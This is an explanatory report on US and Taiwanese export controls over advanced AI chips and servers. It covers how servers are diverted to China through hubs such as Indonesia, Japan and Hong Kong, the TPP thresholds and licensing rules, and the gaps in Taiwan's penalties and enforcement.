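# Taiwan's measures against the smuggling of AI chips to China, and how transshipment hubs are policed

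## How AI servers are made in Taiwan and diverted to China

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Companies in Taiwan manufacture most of these chips and assemble most of the servers that contain them, and some of those servers have reached Chinese buyers without a licence. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over servers that had allegedly gone to China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong, according to the PBS report *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwan's own law did not make it a crime to export AI chips to China without permission, so prosecutors had to look for other offences, such as falsifying documents. Taiwan's government is now working on controls over the chips themselves.

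### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for training and running AI models. Here the term means only chips powerful enough to fall under American export controls. GPUs were first made to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games. AI companies adopted them because they can also process enormous amounts of data, as Hürriyet Daily News explained in *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*.

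Most buyers want AI servers rather than loose chips. An AI server is a computer that holds several AI chips, typically eight, along with memory, networking parts, power supplies and cooling. Some news reports count servers, while others count chips. At eight chips each, the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would hold 592 chips.

Several companies handle a server before it reaches its user. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips but has them made mainly by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, meaning a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Server makers then mount the finished chips in machines. Some of these firms are Taiwanese, such as Quanta, while Super Micro is an American company with a branch in Taiwan. They sell to large customers directly and to smaller ones through distributors. The end user is the person or company that will operate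 the machine. Smuggling depends on the fact that the buyer on the invoice and the consignee on the shipping papers may be somebody else.

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took 75% of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026), which excludes companies that make chips only for themselves. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5% for the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Adding the three smaller Taiwanese foundries in TrendForce's top ten brings the total to 78%. Both counts include chips for phones, cars and other uses, so they understate Taiwan's position in AI chips. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips used in AI above 90%.

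The evidence on assembly is thinner. Taiwan is usually said to produce 90% of the world's AI servers, a figure that Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan produces 90% of the world's AI servers* took from the trade newspaper DigiTimes in about April 2025. The market has grown considerably since then, so the figure is better read as "nearly all" than as a current measurement. As an indication of scale, the financial data firm Visible Alpha (2026) expected Quanta to ship 3.64 million servers of all kinds in 2026, up from 3.04 million the year before. AI systems bring in about two-thirds of Quanta's revenue.

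Makers will ship about 4.6 million AI servers worldwide in 2026 and 5.4 million in 2027, according to a forecast by Taiwan's Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute reported in the Taipei Times (2026). The institute expects the demand to come from the big cloud providers, the developers of AI models, and "neoclouds", younger companies that rent out computing power. A few dozen diverted servers are hard to detect among so many, although the institute's count probably includes many machines too weak to need an American licence.

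### Why Washington and Taipei restrict the trade, and why Beijing objects

In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls by arguing that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make military decisions faster and more accurate, and to commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, a BIS official, said China also uses them to monitor its own citizens. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had been selling to China, but it let some sales resume later that year.

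The newest rule dates from November 2026, and BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese customers from evading the controls by renting computing power in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the purpose of the controls as a whole more broadly than BIS did in 2022, as limiting Chinese companies' ability to build the most capable AI models for both military and civilian purposes.

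Taipei has a more immediate military worry, because China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. The chips might benefit the army that Taiwan would have to fight. For years American officials told Taiwanese officials that the Chinese technology company Huawei was helping that army. The Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that President William Lai's government came to the same conclusion in June 2025 and barred Taiwanese firms from dealing with Huawei or SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, without permission.

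American pressure is the other part of the explanation. Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that Taiwan has been negotiating over trade with Washington and that its economics ministry does not want the island to become a loophole for transshipment. Taiwanese leaders have still been uneasy about restricting the industry that made their stock market the fifth largest in the world. In 2025 they restricted chip exports to South Africa during a diplomatic dispute, then lifted the restrictions two days later. The foreign minister said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon.

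China rejects the security argument. On 17 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the latest American rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls, interfering in normal trade between China and other countries, and holding down China's high-tech industries without justification. The commerce ministry made a similar argument that day and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A Beijing spokesperson responded to Taiwan's decision on Huawei and SMIC by accusing Lai's party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US".

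"Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying one country's law to what people do in another. The term fairly describes the American controls, which apply to shipments between two foreign countries. The dispute is over whether they should, and that depends largely on how far civilian computing can be separated from military computing. Guo's reported remarks did not address the military uses that BIS had named.

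### The agencies

The main American body is BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. It can also check on buyers and shipments abroad, though it has to consider the host government's laws.

Taiwan divides export control among several offices. The Ministry of Economic Affairs sets policy, and its International Trade Administration runs the permit system for strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), Taiwan's legal category of goods that need a permit because of what they are, who receives them or how they will be used. Customs receives the exporter's declaration for each shipment and can inspect the cargo.

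District prosecutors lead criminal investigations and can direct other agencies' officers. The Coast Guard Administration has done much of the searching in the server cases. In May 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung had a Coast Guard unit search 12 locations and then asked the district court to detain three suspects, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*.

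### One server on its way to China

An example with invented companies helps explain the trade's vocabulary. Suppose a distributor in Taipei buys an AI server from an assembler in Taiwan and tells the assembler that a company in Osaka will operate it, but has already agreed to sell it to a data centre in Shenzhen, in southern China.

So far the server has only been sold to a distributor within Taiwan, which breaks no export rule. But if the distributor backed up its lie about Osaka with a forged document, it may already have committed an offence in Taiwan. American law can also punish a conspiracy before any goods move.

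Next the distributor files an export declaration that falsely gives Osaka as the destination, which breaks Taiwanese law. Keelung prosecutors made a similar allegation in May 2026, when they accused the three men of misstating both the goods and their destination. A truthful declaration might have carried less legal risk in Taiwan. If the distributor had written "Shenzhen", and the data centre was not on Taiwan's list of restricted buyers, the authorities could have warned it that it might be breaking American rules, but they could not have prosecuted it for the export itself.

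When the ship leaves Keelung, the shipment is an export under Taiwan's rules but a re-export under American ones, because BIS uses "export" for goods leaving the United States and "re-export" for goods under its rules that go from one foreign country to another. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines these terms and sets out what the American regulations cover, also treats goods that pass through one country on the way to another as going to the final destination. So if the server is subject to American rules, the distributor has re-exported it to China, and without a licence it has broken American law. The violation happened when the ship left Keelung, even though every document on board names Osaka.

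At Osaka a crane moves the container to a second ship. This is transshipment, which means moving goods through a third place on the way to their final destination. If the container stays aboard while the ship calls at the port, shippers more often call it transit. Both are lawful in themselves and routine at large ports. The stop in Osaka makes the route harder to follow, since the papers for the second voyage can start from Japan and leave out Taiwan, but it does not add an offence under the American rules.

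The second ship takes the server to Hong Kong, which the United States treats as part of China for export controls. For BIS, the server has therefore reached China before a lorry takes it across the boundary to Shenzhen. The whole operation is a diversion, which means sending a controlled product to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared or permitted. It began in Keelung, when the distributor shipped the server towards a buyer it had not declared.

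Now change one fact. The distributor is honest, and the Osaka company is a real customer that takes delivery. The voyage from Keelung is then a re-export to Japan, for which the United States does not ordinarily require a licence, and nobody has done anything wrong. Several things could happen afterwards:

- The Osaka company sells the server to another Japanese operator. BIS calls this an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. It is lawful unless the new user or the new use requires a licence.
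- The Osaka company ships the server to Shenzhen. This is a second re-export, and an unlawful one without a licence. The diversion took place in Japan, and the Taipei distributor is in the clear unless it knew, or had reason to know, what its customer was planning.
- The Osaka company keeps the server and rents it over the internet to a firm in Shenzhen. Nothing crosses a border. Since November 2026, though, American rules have also restricted supplying chips to data centres that the supplier knows will provide computing power to Chinese companies above a set amount.

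On 19 November 2026, BIS extended the American licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States. If the honest distributor had sold to a company in Malaysia from that date, it would have needed a licence, and shipping without one would have broken American law even if the server stayed in Malaysia.

The route can also begin outside Taiwan. American prosecutors have charged three people who allegedly had Super Micro servers assembled in the United States, shipped to Taiwan and then re-exported to a company in Southeast Asia. Huang Cheng-han, a researcher at the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, described this route from the indictment at a press conference (Taipei Times, 2026). If the sellers intended the servers for China all along, the shipment to Taiwan was already an export to China under American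 export rules, and Taiwan was a transit point.

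## When United States law covers a server shipped from Taiwan

The hypothetical distributor in Taipei needed an American licence to ship its server to Shenzhen, even though TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, a local firm assembled the server, and it had never been in the United States. A server needs a licence only if two conditions hold. First, it must be "subject to the EAR", meaning that it comes under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes. Second, the regulations must require a licence for that particular sale or shipment. Many products are subject to the EAR, but sellers may send them to most of the world without a licence.

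### Classifying the product

An exporter starts by finding the product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. AI chips come under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. BIS created both entries in October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) split 3A090 into stronger chips (3A090.a) and weaker ones (3A090.b), and added paragraphs ending in ".z" to several other entries.

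Most servers can encrypt data, so an exporter might classify one as an encryption product, which ordinarily faces light controls. But if the server contains chips powerful enough to fall under 3A090, it belongs in the .z paragraph of the encryption entry, and the AI chip controls still apply.

Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power that the American rules use. The notes to 3A090 define it as:

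TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and they make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each one as two operations on their datasheets. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Multiplying the datasheet's teraflops (trillions of operations per second) by the bit length therefore gives the formula's result.

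The rules use a chip's "dense" performance figure. Datasheets often print a "sparse" figure instead, which is usually about twice as high because it assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100 reaches about 1,979 dense teraflops on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same.

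For the newer B300, in the version that goes into eight-chip servers, Nvidia's specifications give about 4,500 dense teraflops at 8 bits, or a TPP of 36,000. At 4 bits they give about 13,500, or 54,000, and this is the figure that counts. (The version in Nvidia's larger liquid-cooled racks is a little faster and comes to about 60,000.)

The main threshold in 3A090.a is a TPP of 4,800. The H100 exceeds it more than three times over and the B300 about eleven times. 3A090.a also covers chips with a TPP of only 1,600 if they have enough performance per square millimetre, which stops designers from splitting one large processor into several small ones. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 296 teraflops at 8 bits. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the bands in 3A090.b begins, so the US government needed a separate step to require licences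 for it in April 2025.

### How American rules reach a product made in Taiwan

BIS has authority over goods in the United States and over American-made goods wherever they are. A chip from one of TSMC's Taiwanese plants is neither, but the foreign direct product rule brings it under American law by extending the regulations to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The rule has several versions, including ones for Russia and for certain companies on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign parties. The version for AI chips is § 734.9(h).

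Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, paragraph (h) covers a product based on how it was made, what it is and where it is going.

The manufacturing test is easy to meet. A product meets it if it is the direct result of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant where a "major component" is itself the direct result of such technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One American-designed etching or inspection machine on the production line is enough, and TSMC's advanced plants have many. The product must also fall under 3A090, 4A090 or one of the related .z paragraphs. The rule still applies once the chip is inside a server, because the text expressly includes chips that will go into a computer bound for a restricted destination.

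Paragraph (h) now covers all destinations. In the text of November 2024, it applied only if the seller knew that the product was going to certain countries or to a company with its headquarters in China or another listed country. A Taiwanese server on its way to an honest customer in Osaka is therefore subject to the EAR from the start, although the sale still needs no licence. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while abolishing most of the regulation that introduced it.

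The de minimis rule is a separate way for a foreign product to come under American law, and people often mistake it for an exemption from all the others. It concerns foreign-made goods that contain controlled American-made parts. If those parts account for more than 25% of the product's value, the product is subject to the EAR when it goes to China. (For a few destinations, such as Iran, the limit is 10%.)

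A server worth $400,000 might contain $300,000 of chips that TSMC made in Taiwan and $20,000 of controlled American networking parts. Its American content would be 5%, far below the limit, but American law would still apply because the foreign direct product rule covers the server regardless of the percentage. If an American factory had made the chips, the American content would be 80%, and American law would cover the server under both the content limit and the foreign direct product rule.

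### When a shipment needs a licence

Once a server is subject to the EAR, its destination helps determine whether it needs a licence. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the relevant ones here are D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (American arms embargoes). China, including Hong Kong, is in all three. AI chips need a licence to go to countries in these groups, apart from a few that also belong to a group of American partners.

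Taiwan is in one of the partner groups, A:6, and in none of the three D groups that trigger the requirement, so sellers can ordinarily send AI chips there without a licence. Washington treated Taiwan even more favourably in the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to require licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS (2025) named 19 favoured destinations, including the United States, and said it would presume approval of applications to supply them. The list included Taiwan but not Singapore or Malaysia. BIS never enforced the rule and formally abolished it in November 2026.

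A licence can also be required because of who the buyer is. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed one to supply AI chips to any company that is headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. An earlier version of BIS's § 744.23 gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre abroad.

For about a year it was unclear whether this requirement still applied everywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements in that rule. This left open whether Chinese companies with subsidiaries in places like Malaysia were free to buy chips, a question Quartz (2026) reported when BIS answered it on 31 May 2026. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states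 that the requirement had applied all along, but that genuine data centre operators did not, for the time being, have to stop using chips they already had. The guidance may be legally correct, but a year of doubt helps anyone who wants to argue that they did not knowingly break the rule.

A sale inside Taiwan is an in-country transfer, and it can need an American licence too. Suppose the Taipei distributor has one server and three possible customers:

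- A Taiwanese university wants it for its own research. No licence is necessary.
- The Taipei branch of a Beijing company wants it for an office in the same building as the distributor. The sale needs a licence, which BIS would presumptively refuse, even though the server only moves up two floors.
- A Taiwanese trading company wants it, and the distributor knows that the trader will send it to Shenzhen without a licence. The buyer's nationality is no obstacle, but American rules forbid a seller to go ahead with a deal knowing that a violation is about to follow.

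"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS may infer that awareness if a seller disregarded the facts or deliberately failed to look into them. If the trading company was founded last month, has no data centre and wants delivery to a freight warehouse, BIS may still find that the distributor had knowledge even if it asked no questions.

### The rule of November 2026

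BIS put a new rule into effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the bureau takes comments. According to the bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the timing to President Trump's trip to China that week and to press reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

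The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within those countries. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau gives a higher than normal risk of diversion as its reason. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's vocabulary.)

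The exception for customers with American headquarters also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. The exception makes some sense as a way to prevent diversion, since American companies have more to lose from breaking American law, but it also gives them a commercial advantage over local firms.

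The 50 servers that allegedly went to China through Indonesia would now be covered by the list of countries. Even an honest sale to an Indonesian buyer would need an American licence, unless the buyer belonged to an American company, so BIS could examine the customer before the servers left Taiwan. The eight servers that allegedly went through Japan would still not be covered, because Japan is not on the list, and an exporter whose papers named a Japanese company would not apply for an American licence.

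BIS already presumed that any advanced processor a foundry makes for an outside designer is a 3A090.a chip for data centres, unless someone shows otherwise. The new rule also leaves designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This matters to TSMC because a Chinese company can obtain AI chips without smuggling servers, by designing its own and having a foreign foundry make them.

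### Data centres with Chinese customers

The rule also adds § 744.24, which covers data centres "wherever located", including those in Taiwan and Japan. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS decides on applications case by case. The restriction depends on where the customers or their ultimate parents are based, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it as a restriction on data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

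Under the regulations, licence applicants must calculate the aggregate TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each, according to the unofficial online copy on CustomsMobile. The threshold is equivalent to the following amounts of hardware, based on manufacturers' specifications and assuming eight chips per server. The MI325X is a chip from AMD, an American competitor of Nvidia.

| Chip | Dense teraflops × bits | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Servers |
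|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 × 8 | 20,920 | 574 | 72 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 |

A data centre operator cannot get around the limit just by dividing the chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that "linked" data centres count together if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. It is less clear how to count several small customers, because BIS sometimes refers to computing power for "an entity" and sometimes to computing power for "companies". An operator with five Chinese tenants would be prudent to add up the computing power it provides to all of them.

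Sellers cannot use the de minimis rule to avoid § 744.24. If a foreign server contains American-made chips and the seller knows the server is for such a data centre, the requirement applies however small the chips' share of the server's value.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same security threat. This exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and an inspector looking at the machines would not be able to tell which they were used for.

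### Renting computing power is not smuggling

Before this rule, Chinese companies could lawfully rent AI chips in other countries in any quantity. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the American law firm Wiley. The regulations control the movement of goods, software and technology. A customer who sends data to a server in Tokyo receives the results of the computation but not the chip.

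The new rule largely keeps that reasoning. BIS restricts the supply of chips to a data centre that will rent out too much computing power to Chinese companies, rather than treating the rental itself as an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the old position remains in the rule's text but has become significantly narrower.

The restriction can apply long after delivery. Suppose a Japanese company buys 1,000 H100s for Japanese customers, then signs a contract a year later to rent 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The rental puts it over the threshold. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, so the company needs a licence although no chip has moved. Data centres that were providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise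 they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. If customers could rent lawfully under the opinions of 2009 and 2014, it is not obvious that BIS can fault the same rentals now.

The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would have a total TPP of about 9.4 million if they all held H100s. A company in Shenzhen could rent all of them from an independent Japanese data centre and remain below the threshold. But shipping even one of them to Shenzhen without a licence would break American law, because no quantity of hardware is exempt. The company also could not buy the servers for its own data centre in Japan, because the headquarters rule applies even to a single chip.

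With B300s, the same 74 servers would total about 32 million, and renting them all to the Shenzhen company would require a licence. Renting them without one would be a violation, but not diversion in the sense of hardware ending up in the wrong country. Estimates of how much American computing power Chinese companies use may therefore include chips that are in Malaysia or Japan, as stated in their export papers.

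### Licensed sales to China

An AI chip in China may be there legally. On 15 January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to customers in China and Macau. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such applications. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the change to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, but faster memory. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,920. The B300 is far over the TPP limit, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications to sell it.

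Qualifying for review does not mean getting a licence. The seller has to certify, among other things, that:

- exports will not delay any order from American customers or take foundry capacity away from them;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the Chinese recipient will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access;
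- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before they leave.

The applicant must also list remote users from China and several other countries. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, so it was not planning for many small buyers, although one application can cover many chips.

The most important limit for Taiwan is that the new policy applies only to exports from the United States. If a Taiwanese company applies to export H200s directly from Taiwan to China, BIS still presumes refusal. To qualify for the more favourable policy, an H200 made in Taiwan must first be shipped to the United States, where the laboratory can test a sample of the batch. BIS's summary of the November rule lists no change to this arrangement.

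Licensing complicates enforcement. Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence that somebody had broken American law. Investigators now have to find out whether that particular chip was exported under a licence, which a photograph of the server can't show. A B300 in China is still much stronger evidence of a violation, because BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for exporting them there.

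### How BIS enforces its rules abroad

American law places requirements on a distributor in Taipei, but enforcing them is harder because BIS has no police powers in Taiwan.

The main tool the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses abroad is the end-use check. Before granting a licence, BIS can send someone to check that the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. After shipment, it can send someone to check that the goods are where they should be. Export control officers posted to American missions abroad make many of these visits, and other American officials help. They need the company's consent to enter and, in some countries, the government's as well. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials attend them.

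Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, BIS can put the foreign company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with that company more cumbersome. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which usually means that sellers need a licence to supply it with anything subject to the EAR. BIS can also add companies to the Entity List for evasive or misleading behaviour over these checks. *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities*, by the American trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a batch of 46 additions in six countries, including two in Malaysia and one in Singapore, where such behaviour was among BIS's reasons.

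A BIS listing can be disastrous for a real manufacturer, which may lose access to American chips, software and machine parts. It is a weaker threat to a trading company set up for a single order, because by the time BIS lists the company, the servers are in China and the owners can register another one.

American prosecutors can go further and bring criminal charges. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. But they need the defendant in an American courtroom, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan. A 2002 legal assistance agreement lets the two sides request evidence from each other, but a suspect who stays in Taiwan may remain out of reach of American courts indefinitely.

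The remaining option is to put pressure on governments. In the November rule BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a move to a more restricted country group. Taiwan has a great deal to lose from any of these, which helps explain its plan to control AI chips under its own law. Until it does, Taiwanese prosecutors who hear from BIS about a suspicious shipment can search a warehouse or arrest its owner only if they suspect an offence under Taiwanese law.

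## Control by buyer: Taiwan's export law and its blacklist

Taiwan controls exports mainly through the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), which dates from 1993 and was last amended in December 2019. Article 11 allows free trade unless the government has a reason to restrict it, such as national defence or a treaty. Under Article 13, exporters of strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) need a permit, must declare the goods' use and end user truthfully, and may not change either without permission.

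The ministry specifies the controlled goods and the destinations treated most strictly by public notice, not in the Act itself, so it can widen or narrow the controls without new legislation.

### What counts as a strategic high-tech commodity

Some goods need a permit because of what they are, which is control by product. The ministry keeps a list of dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses, and a list of general military goods. It also keeps extra lists for a few countries, such as Iran and Russia. Taiwan doesn't belong to any of the four international groups that coordinate export controls, but it models its list on theirs, and in 2009 it adopted the European Union's dual-use and military lists, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*.

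Goods on none of these lists can still need a permit because of who is buying them or what the buyer may do with them. Taiwan has had a "catch-all" rule of this kind since January 2004. The ministry's notice on categories and destinations, *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022), applies it to unlisted goods that might help somebody produce nuclear, biological, chemical, missile or similar weapons. The notice then gives eight circumstances, any one of which is enough. One is that the foreign buyer is on Taiwan's blacklist, or that the authorities have named that buyer to the exporter individually. This is control by buyer. Most of the others are warning signs, including these:

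- The buyer will not explain the use or name the end user, or has almost no business history.
- The product does not suit the buyer's business or the technical level of the country.
- The final consignee is a freight forwarder, or the buyer changes the consignee at short notice.
- The packaging or the route is abnormal for no particular reason.

EY's *安永稅務焦點* (2026), a newsletter from the accounting firm's Taiwanese branch, gives the example of a small bakery that orders a sophisticated computer.

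Companies on the blacklist can still buy from Taiwan, but anything they buy, even an office chair, counts as an SHTC and needs a permit. Business Recorder's *Taiwan adds Chinese tech champions to export control list* refers to approval for "any products", while MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) refers to a permit for "controlled items". The two descriptions are consistent, because the notice makes all goods for a blacklisted buyer controlled items.

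### Getting a permit

An exporter applies to the International Trade Administration for a permit, with the transaction papers and evidence of the end use, which can be a certificate from the importing country's government or a written assurance from the buyer. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), a permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme can get three-year permits that cover many buyers and countries. The ministry can waive the permit for these companies' shipments to the United States or Japan if the company has checked that the foreign party is not on the blacklist.

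An official flowchart, *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), allows three working days for an ordinary application. Applications get more checks if the buyer is on the blacklist or a second "watch list", or if officials have other doubts about the buyer. The agency responsible for the product type has ten working days to judge whether the declared use fits the product. Taiwan's offices abroad, or other agencies, have 15 working days to look into the buyer. The trade administration also asks for the opinion of an American unit that helps with checks. Disputed cases then go to a meeting of several agencies, and cases that raise policy questions go to a senior group.

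Article 17 of the regulations can also bring US export controls into Taiwan's permit process. If a company imported the goods into Taiwan and the original exporting country requires its own approval for re-export, the applicant must attach that approval. A distributor that wanted to sell Huawei a server assembled in California would therefore have to show Taiwanese officials a BIS licence. But this requirement applies only to goods that need a Taiwanese permit.

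### Who can go to prison

Only Article 27 of the Act carries a prison sentence. The other penalties are administrative, and the trade administration imposes them without a criminal trial.

| Article | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Exporting SHTC to a restricted area without a permit; diverting goods to a restricted area before they reach Taiwan, after obtaining a Taiwanese import certificate; switching imported SHTC to weapons production without permission | Up to five years in prison, short-term detention, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or a fine on top of either |
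| 27-1 | The same conduct | Suspension from trading for one month to one year, or loss of the trader's registration |
| 27-2 | Exporting SHTC to any other destination without a permit, and similar breaches outside the restricted areas | A fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspension, or loss of registration |
| 28 | Obtaining a permit by fraud, departing from its terms, refusing an inspection, or breaking a trade ban | A warning, a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, or suspension; loss of registration in some serious cases |

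An exporter's risk of prison therefore depends largely on which places are "restricted areas". The 2022 notice names Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and mainland China, but it restricts China only for 12 kinds of machine used to make semiconductor wafers, such as lithography, etching and ion implantation equipment. All other SHTC can go to China under the rules for ordinary destinations. EY gave the same list and the same limit for China in January 2026.

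As a result, a Taiwanese company commits a crime if it ships an etching machine to any customer in mainland China without a permit, but faces only the administrative penalties in Article 27-2 if it breaks Article 13 by shipping AI servers to Huawei without one. This is consistent with the Taipei Times report of June 2026 that stricter controls on AI chips would let Taiwan prosecute their smuggling to China as a crime "for the first time".

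The gap goes back to a decision to make trade with China easier. *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012) describes a ministry proposal to stop treating China as a restricted area, except for the same 12 kinds of machine, which would remove criminal liability for other goods. China was then on the restricted list with Iran and North Korea. Nobody was training large AI models on servers from Taiwan at the time, and chipmaking machines must have seemed the technology most worth protecting.

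The administrative fine is small for this trade. The maximum of NT$3 million is about $92,500 at the exchange rate in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*, less than a quarter of the price of one $400,000 server. Taiwan's Administrative Penalty Act lets agencies exceed the maximum to take away an offender's profit, but they first have to work out what the profit was. Losing the right to export would hurt an established server maker much more than the fine, but it would hardly matter to a company set up to handle one order.

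Courts apply Article 27 to companies as well as people. The article makes an employer liable to a fine when an employee commits one of its offences in the course of business. In one Foreign Trade Act case, prosecutors and GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte, both appealed a January 2023 district court ruling, and Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) dismissed the appeals. The case began with a sales manager who could approve orders of up to 100 units on her own. The court found that the company had a duty to set up export compliance procedures, train its staff in them and check that they followed them.

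The limit for China also affects goods that only pass through Taiwan. Article 13 requires permission to transship certain SHTC through a Taiwanese port, or store them in a bonded warehouse or free trade zone, only if they are going to a restricted area. China is not a restricted area for AI servers, so a container of them could change ships at Kaohsiung on its way to Shanghai without a Taiwanese permit. As the notice is worded, this holds even if the buyer is Huawei.

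### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, and a year later extended the foreign direct product rule to stop foundries such as TSMC from making chips to Huawei's designs. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. A die is the bare piece of silicon that a packaging plant joins to memory and a base to make a finished chip.

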